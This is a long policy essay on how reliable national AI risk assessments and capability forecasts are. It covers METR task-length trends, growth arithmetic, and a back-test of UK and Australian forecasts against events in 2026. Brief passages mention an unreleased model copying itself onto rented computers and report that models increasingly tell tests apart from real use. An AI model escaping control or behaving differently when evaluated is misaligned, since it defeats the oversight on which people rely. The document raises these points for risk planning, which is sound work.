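This defence works better for dealing with damage than for stopping its cause. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody has to detect it, and one agency has to take charge and have the legal power to get the computers shut down. Generators and bottled water don't help with these tasks. The separate AI risk register may cover such questions, but a company or local authority that plans from the public register won't find them there.

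The two approaches are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of Britain's national response capabilities, in which a team played the adversary for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues want to keep the register and add AI scenarios to that exercise. The main obstacle is expert time. A single rater comparing 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would have to make 1,820 assessments, each with up to five parts. Mengesha and colleagues also found no public body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments.

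## Why projections become less reliable at longer horizons

Britain's cyber security analysts look two or three years ahead, while Australia's minister asked his academies about the next ten. AI has been improving roughly exponentially, so a small error in the estimated growth rate produces a much larger error in a ten-year projection than in a two- or three-year one.

Suppose one analyst thinks that task length doubles every seven months and another thinks it doubles every four. Each projects growth as

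growth = 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Gap between the projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11-fold | 64-fold | 6-fold |
| 5 | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 86-fold |
| 10 | 145,000-fold | 1.1 billion-fold | 7,400-fold |

The ratio between the two analysts' projections doubles about every nine months, even though neither changes her assumptions. If both start from a task length of 12 hours, one expects AI to complete tasks of about three working weeks after two years, and the other expects about 19 working weeks. A minister could plan for either. After ten years, the projections are about 870 working years and more than six million working years, and nobody gives a person a task of either length.

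### How METR measures task length

METR starts by finding out how long people take. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cyber security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

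Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time a person needs to do the task. A higher a means a more capable system, and a higher b means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the task length is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, an AI with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a task length of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. It would succeed at 77% of tasks a quarter of that length and 23% of tasks four times that length.

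Task length refers to the time a person needs, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a task length of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that size, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less time.

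METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and software can score the answers. METR later found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. That seems too harsh, because even artificial tasks can show that one model is better than its predecessor. But Witkin is right that a ministry shouldn't use the graph to forecast job losses.

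The measure is also least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to a projection. In the version METR (2026) released in January, people had timed only 5 of 31 long tasks, and the other times were estimates. By May, METR was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The British scenarios' figure of 12 hours for February 2026 is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show the limits of its abilities.

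Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The British series starts at 4 minutes, within this easier range, so some of its 180-fold rise may have required less improvement than the same multiple would at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth in task length has been exponential.

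### Choosing a doubling time

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the trend may have sped up in 2024. The Government Office for Science still quotes a seven-month doubling in its 2026 scenarios, but its own two data points imply a doubling about every three months. A department using that document could therefore project either 210-fold growth from June 2026 to the end of 2030, based on the seven-month doubling, or 260,000-fold growth, based on the three-month doubling.

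The three-month figure depends heavily on its starting date. The British team gives 4 minutes for March 2024, but Lee gives the same 4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Counting from GPT-4's release lengthens the doubling time to 4.7 months.

METR's own estimates in January 2026 varied just as much with the starting year.

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied growth in five years |
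|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 630-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 16,000-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.5 million-fold |

An analyst could defend any of these rows. The long series includes more models but may average a slow period with a fast one. The short series is more current, but a few good releases can look like a new trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this problem affected a forecast less than a year ahead. The long-run trend implied a task length of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and within two months she thought even that was much too low.

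METR published its newest estimate of how fast AI task length is growing on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 roughly triples the projected five-year increase in task length, from 33,000-fold to 104,000-fold.

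METR's critics have mostly questioned the level of its time-horizon curve, but an error in the slope distorts long-range projections more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, an error in level stays the same size however far ahead the analyst looks, while an error in the doubling time compounds. If the true doubling time is 4.4 months and an analyst uses 4, the projection is about 1.5 times too high after two years, 2.6 times after five and 6.6 times after ten. Knowing how capable AI is today therefore matters more for a two-year assessment, while knowing the growth rate matters more beyond about five years.

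### Growth may reach a limit

A shortage of chips, data or electricity could make growth level off. This would be hard to predict from the trend because growth towards a limit looks almost exactly like unlimited growth until the limit is fairly close.

Suppose two countries forecast the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Both assume that it doubles every seven months at first, but one expects a shortage to eventually stop growth at 1,000 times today's level, while the other puts the ceiling at a million times. If growth follows the usual S-shaped curve, the forecasts differ by about 1% after two years. That is far too little for METR to detect, so neither government could use two years of data to decide which forecast to believe. After five years, the first forecast gives 275-fold growth and the second 380-fold. After ten, the first has levelled off at just under 1,000-fold and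 the second has reached about 127,000-fold.

METR tried to avoid this problem by not fitting an S-curve. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and with data from only the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These reasons support using an exponential curve to describe past progress, but they don't give us reason to expect the trend to continue for ten years.

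Even researchers with inside access to an AI company have trouble predicting what will limit progress. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they had little confidence in this conclusion, and their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the visit. A ministry using public sources to assess the next ten years should be even less confident in its conclusions.

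### Effects depend on one another

Many effects of AI can happen only after other changes, and the uncertainty about each change adds up. Suppose a government wants to know when AI will decide most routine benefit claims. A reliable system might be one to four years away. Parliament might then need one to three years to allow its use, and the benefits agency another two to five to rebuild its computer systems. The whole process could take four to twelve years, a range of eight years, although the range for each step is at most three. The errors may not cancel out, because a scandal in an early trial could delay both the law and the rebuilding.

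AI's effect on AI research is harder still to project because it feeds back on itself. In the same study, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If a seven-month doubling time shrank in proportion, it would become 5.4 months with a 1.3-fold speed-up and 2.3 months with a 3-fold speed-up. Over five years, those doubling times would produce 2,300-fold and 55-million-fold growth, respectively.

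Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The two explanations might imply much the same progress over the next year, but they diverge over ten years because companies will eventually run out of money to add, whereas a feedback loop could grow stronger as models improve.

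### Governments and firms react

People who see a projection of AI progress can respond in ways that change the outcome. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat each other's scores on METR's chart and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Those efforts make the projection more likely to come true. The chart also encouraged calls to slow AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, as Nguyen and Fithian note. If those campaigns succeed, the chart will have contributed to slower progress than it projected.

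A longer horizon leaves more time for people to react to the technology and to forecasts about it. A new law may take two years to pass and enforce, so it can do little to make a two-year projection wrong. Over ten years, voters can replace a government more than once, investors can lose patience, and a frightening forecast can lead to a treaty.

### Capability on a test and use at work

The last source of error is the gap between what a model can do on METR's tasks and what people get from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this gap. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models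 to users.

These are large improvements, but a success rate of just under half on two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of METR's figure of a working week. At the stricter standard of 80% success, Naam calculates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating METR's results gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's OpenAI figure isn't a direct measurement, because it includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

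A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would matter less over longer periods. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. That delay would make a two-year projection badly wrong but shift a ten-year one by less than two years. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which is more worrying for long-range assessments. If so, task length is growing more slowly in real work than on the benchmark, and the projection error compounds over time.

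AI progress on some work may hardly follow METR's time-horizon curve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check each answer. Training them to choose research directions is much harder because nobody may know for years whether a choice was good.

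Individual productivity is a poor guide to an organisation's output. Infobae reported that some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The employee's code may still have to wait for a colleague's review or an available computer.

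### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The record of AI forecasting is too short to show how much less reliable long-range projections have been, because scores for recent forecasts cover only a year or two. But Sarma and colleagues show that long-range projections are unstable. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the estimates differ so much, at least one in each pair must be badly wrong.

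*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past forecasts with what happened and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. However, experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether a technology would arrive, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

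The forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, so a government can't correct them by adding a few years. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, which is encouraging for AI, although the researchers could not explain the difference. The advantage of quantitative methods is less encouraging because they work best on a steady trend, and METR's doubling time ranges from about three to six and a half months depending on which years an analyst includes.

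The best evidence for long-range forecasting comes from *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), in which experts used public information to assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate by several measures, and significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as new weapons.

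This result deserves some weight because AI is an information technology. A minister could reasonably trust a forecast that armed forces will use AI to sort satellite images in 2045. But armed forces often take decades to develop and buy equipment, so forecasters in the 1990s could probably see early versions of much of what would be in service by 2020. ChatGPT spread much faster than such equipment does. The military forecasts also mainly concerned what technology could do, whereas national assessments have to cover jobs, schools and elections as well.

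To test whether experts can foresee such social and political changes, the political scientist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. That would put Australia's five-year question at about the limit of useful expert judgement and its ten-year question beyond it.

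*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage. As a rough test before commissioning a ten-year forecast, a government could check whether its experts can beat well-informed outsiders over one or two years.

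The researchers deliberately chose subjects that rarely change, which makes long forecasts much easier. If a border has a 1% chance of moving in any year, someone who predicts no change over 25 years will be right 78% of the time without knowing anything about the country. The same strategy would fail for AI capability, because "no change" has been wrong every year since 2019. It could work for slower-changing subjects in a national assessment, such as the power grid or the supply of doctors. An expert's ten-year estimate for those subjects may be useful even if nobody can predict what models will be able to do in 2036.

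## How the assessments compare with later events

Tetlock could grade experts' forecasts because each one named an event and a date. National assessments contain far fewer such forecasts, but the periods covered by the early assessments have ended or nearly ended. Australia's two-year period ended in March 2025, the British government's first assessment of generative AI covered only the period "to 2025", and the House of Lords committee's three-year period ends in February 2027.

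### A test for old forecasts

The test covers statements that have an end date and seem specific enough to check. A statement counts as borne out if events matched it and wrong if they contradicted it. It counts as too vague if almost any outcome would have fitted it, or if checking it would require figures that nobody collects. Vague statements stay in the table because dropping them would make the assessments look more precise than they were.

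If analysts called a development "unlikely" and it happened, that judgement is marked "wrong". However, the analysts' accuracy can only be measured across all their judgements of probability.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated, hardened company network without help in every completed run. Such simulations, called cyber ranges, are used for practising attacks. The institute had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and until April 2026 no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending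 the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

From September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The NCSC's earlier *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

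The table applies the test to the Australian review, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the two NCSC assessments and the Lords report.

| Assessment and end date | Statement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues, March 2025 | A shortage of AI skills over two to five years | Too vague | No size given, and the range runs to March 2028 |
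| UK government, 2025 | Progress unlikely to slow | Borne out | Task length rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 (Government Office for Science) |
| UK government, 2025 | Open models highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones | Borne out | In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still placed open models behind the frontier |
| UK government, 2025 | Full automation of hacking unlikely | Borne out | No model beat the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network until April 2026 |
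| UK government, 2025 | Criminals highly likely to adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else | Too vague | Checking it would take a count of criminal users |
| UK government, 2026 | Synthetic media "could" be a large proportion of online content | Too vague | "Could" and "large" fit any outcome |
| NCSC, January 2026 | AI almost certain to raise the volume and impact of attacks | Borne out | The NCSC later described criminals doing both |
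| NCSC, start of 2025 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely | Borne out | In May 2025 the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to master them in the near term |
| NCSC, 2027 | Attacks almost certain to become more frequent and intense | Borne out | "Marked rise" from September 2026 |
| NCSC, 2027 | AI highly likely to improve existing methods instead of creating new ones | Borne out so far | The NCSC found the attacks of autumn 2026 not novel |
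| NCSC, 2027 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | Wrong | The AI Security Institute's results of December 2026 |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2027 | Open models unlikely to outclass the best closed ones | Borne out so far | As for the government's similar statement |
| Lords committee, February 2027 | Some improvement in areas such as complex tasks highly likely | Borne out | The rise in task length |
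| Lords committee, February 2027 | Catastrophic event not likely | Borne out so far | No such event by early December 2026 |
| Lords committee, February 2027 | Realistic possibility of game-changing leaps in solving real-world problems | Too vague | A 40% to 50% chance fits either outcome |

Ten of the 15 statements have held and only one is wrong, but this score overstates how well the assessors predicted events. Most of the ten predicted either that a trend would continue or that nothing dramatic would happen soon, and someone who knew little about AI could have done the same. The UK government's prediction that private companies would remain key actors in advanced AI research to 2025 was a safe one, because by the government's own count, companies working alone had built 20 of the 21 notable AI systems of 2022.

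The NCSC also supplied much of the evidence on its own forecasts. Its later description of criminals using AI nearly repeats the wording of the January 2024 judgement, which the announcement cites in its next sentence, so the description is weak confirmation. A figure for the increase in attacks would have been much stronger evidence.

The four judgements in which officials used the word "unlikely" are a better test. They concerned a slowdown in progress, fully automated hacking by 2025, advanced uses before 2025, and fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. The official yardstick defines "unlikely" as a 25% to 35% chance, so between 1.0 and 1.4 of the four developments would be expected to occur, and one did. This is consistent with the analysts being well calibrated, but four judgements are far too few to show that they are.

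Australia's row is the least informative. Two events before March 2025 mattered a good deal to a country considering whether to build its own models. AI systems began to change from passive chatbots into agents, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to the Government Office for Science, it had trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors' systems. The review's forecast of a skills shortage has no bearing on either event. The review was not wrong about those two years, but it contained almost nothing that could be checked against them.

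The Lords committee cited specific forecasts by Epoch, a research group, that outsiders still can't check. Epoch estimated that the cost of developing a leading model could reach $600 million to $3 billion within three years, and that developers would exhaust high-quality public data in the same period. Developers seldom publish the cost of a single model or a full list of its training data. They may have run out of good public text and switched to substitutes, such as text generated by other models, without outsiders knowing.

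### Was the NCSC wrong about automated attacks?

The NCSC's forecast arguably still stands. The AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated network with no defenders, and the attackers that the NCSC describes were still using familiar methods in November. Nobody has shown that a criminal can use a model to steal money from a well-defended bank without doing further work themselves.

But the NCSC wrote about the development of such attacks, which comes before their widespread use. It also stated, without a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". On the institute's range, the models found their way through a hardened network without needing a skilled person in the loop. The NCSC seems to have underestimated what AI could do but to have been right about what attackers would do with it. The result came before 2027 began, so it doesn't matter here whether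 "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most AI tests, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

The November statement suggests that a company's security team could stop nearly all present attacks by spending on prompt updates and access control. The December result suggests that this may not be enough for long, since a takeover that cost $168 in computing would be cheap to repeat against thousands of companies. How long it will be enough depends partly on how soon attackers get models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

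### The lowest capability level and the proofs of autumn 2026

The British scenarios of June 2026 run to 2030, but events have already overtaken part of their lowest level of AI capability. At that level, AI in 2030 still cannot drive scientific breakthroughs by itself and remains weak at open-ended work, reliability and learning after deployment. The scores span what the team considered plausible, so this level is meant to be a floor. The Government Office for Science described outcomes for 2030 instead of tracking individual models to try to keep the scenarios from going out of date.

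In mathematics, AI was near this floor before the scenarios came out on 15 June 2026. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt judged in January that the ability of current models was at about the level of a contest problem. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. It was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

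The pace then increased. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Astra had produced new results on ten major mathematics problems by early August, and the computing used to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at public prices. OpenAI had tried other famous problems without success. In September, one of its models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move.

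On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 of the 4,000 problems it had set its agents, as reported in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On average each solution used as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. In most cases OpenAI gave the model a single prompt, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and by one ranking the results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

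One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture. Its proof implies that for many optimisation problems, such as finding the best way to divide up a network, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released a version of the proof that can be verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment answers, at least in this case, the suspicion that AI only recombines known techniques.

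On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it while working with Claude, the company's model. Others soon verified the proof in Lean and cut the code to 300,000 lines, then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Although this result is more famous than the Unique Games proof, it is a weaker test of the British scenarios. A mathematician worked with the model, so it is weaker evidence that AI can produce a breakthrough with little help.

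The statement that AI cannot drive breakthroughs was out of date for mathematics and theoretical computer science within four months of publication. The same conclusion is not justified for the rest of science or the rest of the capability level.

OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the problems they attempted, a surprisingly high share for problems this difficult. The failed attempts did little harm because mathematics is unusually easy to check, and a proof checker can reject a faulty argument with almost no effort. Of the 372 results, 127 came with code for such a check, and the three papers that OpenAI later withdrew had none. A hospital has no program that can reject a bad treatment before a patient receives it, so a model with a 9% success rate would be far too unreliable there, even though it can transform mathematics.

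Physics and biology depend on experiments, which take time however good the theory is. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, but it fits the argument in its article *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* that AI's ability depends heavily on whether a question has a correct answer that is easy to recognise.

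The comparison also depends on what "driving" a breakthrough means, because people chose the 4,000 problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. Even a correct proof may not be understood straight away. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the computer-checked code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians reading the paper may therefore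 have been studying a different argument from the one the computer verified.

The proofs are even weaker evidence about the other weaknesses in the lowest capability level. A model can find a proof in a few hours and retain nothing of it the next day, so a proof is no evidence of learning after deployment. METR and OpenAI both found this autumn that models were still unreliable on open-ended work.

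In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers guesses that a model capable of solving a Millennium Prize problem will be capable of "lots of other things". The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's models also excelled at hacking, but this offers his guess only limited support, because a computer can check whether an attacker controls a network almost as easily as it can check a proof. His guess needs to be tested in a field where success is slow or hard to recognise, such as designing a school curriculum.

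The lowest level could still describe AI in 2030 quite well if it included an exception for mathematics. Such an exception would be easier to make with the OECD's nine scales than with Britain's single capability score.

### Todd's scores for 18 months of forecasts

Government assessments give few numbers for capability, so forecasting errors have to be measured using surveys and individual forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own, with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

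| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major unsolved mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
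| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, and most people's were even lower. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He may have overestimated how much leading AI companies would earn, which he expected to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

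*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, was one of the most aggressive forecasts and also one of the most accurate. Events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which would put the world about two to five months behind the scenario after 18 months. But it forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below the roughly $65 billion that Anthropic was earning.

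Todd blames two mistakes for his early errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued. He also misread low test scores. If a model's score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, adding 5 points every six months gives a forecast of 20% after another year, while doubling the score every six months gives 40%. Scores can't keep doubling, since they stop at 100%, but doubling has worked better for forecasting from low scores.

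Some forecasts were accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. So the information needed for a good forecast was available, and a government's estimate would have depended heavily on which group it asked.

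Earlier experts also did well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a six-year-old survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". But in October 2023 the British government wrote that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations. Both can be correct, because they concern different forecasts and periods. Together they suggest that experts don't always underestimate AI progress, and that a government shouldn't multiply every forecast by the size of the last error.

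Most forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025), people gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. On a question about AI's rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected great change and among those who expected little.

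### Capability, the economy and society

Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects. Test scores and revenue are measured in different units, so the errors are compared here by how far each forecast lagged behind events. The AI researchers' forecast lagged by 28 years on a major mathematics problem. Todd's lagged by more than three years on FrontierMath, the typical forecaster's by about eight months on task length, and the superforecasters' by at least five months on revenue. Most forecasters have been right so far on GDP and employment.

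Part of this pattern comes from the questions themselves. A forecast can be 28 years too slow only if it reaches as far as 2054, and the revenue forecast covered less than two years. "No large effects by 2026" was also an easy forecast because it predicted little change. Forecasters were right not to expect a sudden upheaval, but that doesn't show that they know how large the effect is. The extra productivity growth that the OECD thinks current adoption could bring is small enough to be hidden by an economy's normal fluctuations.

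In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds it more puzzling as a result that AI has brought neither growth nor job losses. This is less puzzling if adoption takes a decade, as most of the economic projections assume, because both optimists and pessimists about the 2030s would then have expected little effect on growth or jobs in 2026.

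At the end of 2025, the share of work tasks done with AI's help was over 40% higher than most forecasters had predicted. If adoption keeps exceeding forecasts, economic projections based on the slow spread of electricity or computers will also prove too low, and the current gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effects will turn out to have been mostly a delay.

The assessments contain hardly any predictions about social effects that can be compared with later events. The UK government named no measure for its judgement on political risks, and neither the Australian nor the Dutch study estimated how many people would come to depend on AI companions. A forecast that, for example, one British teenager in five will talk to an AI companion every day by the end of 2028 might well be wrong, but a survey could check it within weeks of the deadline.

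## Revising assessments and using them in policy

Ministers often have to make decisions before anyone can check the forecasts they are given. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

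Collingridge worried about technology that becomes hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, a bad rule can be hard to change too. Suppose officials see a 40% chance that an AI product does serious harm. Banning it would have a net benefit of £100 million a year if the product does serious harm and a net cost of £40 million a year if it doesn't. Two years of research would show whether it does.

| Choice | Expected benefit over ten years |
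|---|---|
| Ban now, and repeal the ban if research shows no harm | £352 million |
| Wait two years, then decide | £320 million |
| Ban now, with no way to repeal | £160 million |

In this example, acting early is the best choice if the government can reverse the ban and the worst if it can't. The example leaves out irreversible harm, and including it would favour acting sooner. It also assumes that waiting produces better evidence, which is doubtful for some risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

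*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that governments decide in advance what evidence would justify action. They would write "if-then" rules, such as "if a model takes over a hardened network without help, then only vetted users may have it", and review them every three or six months. This avoids both a premature ban and a long argument after the evidence arrives. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, and it depends on measuring the right thing. No single test result would show, for example, that teenagers had become too dependent on AI companions.

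### A yearly report with shorter updates

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit of 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and a panel from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

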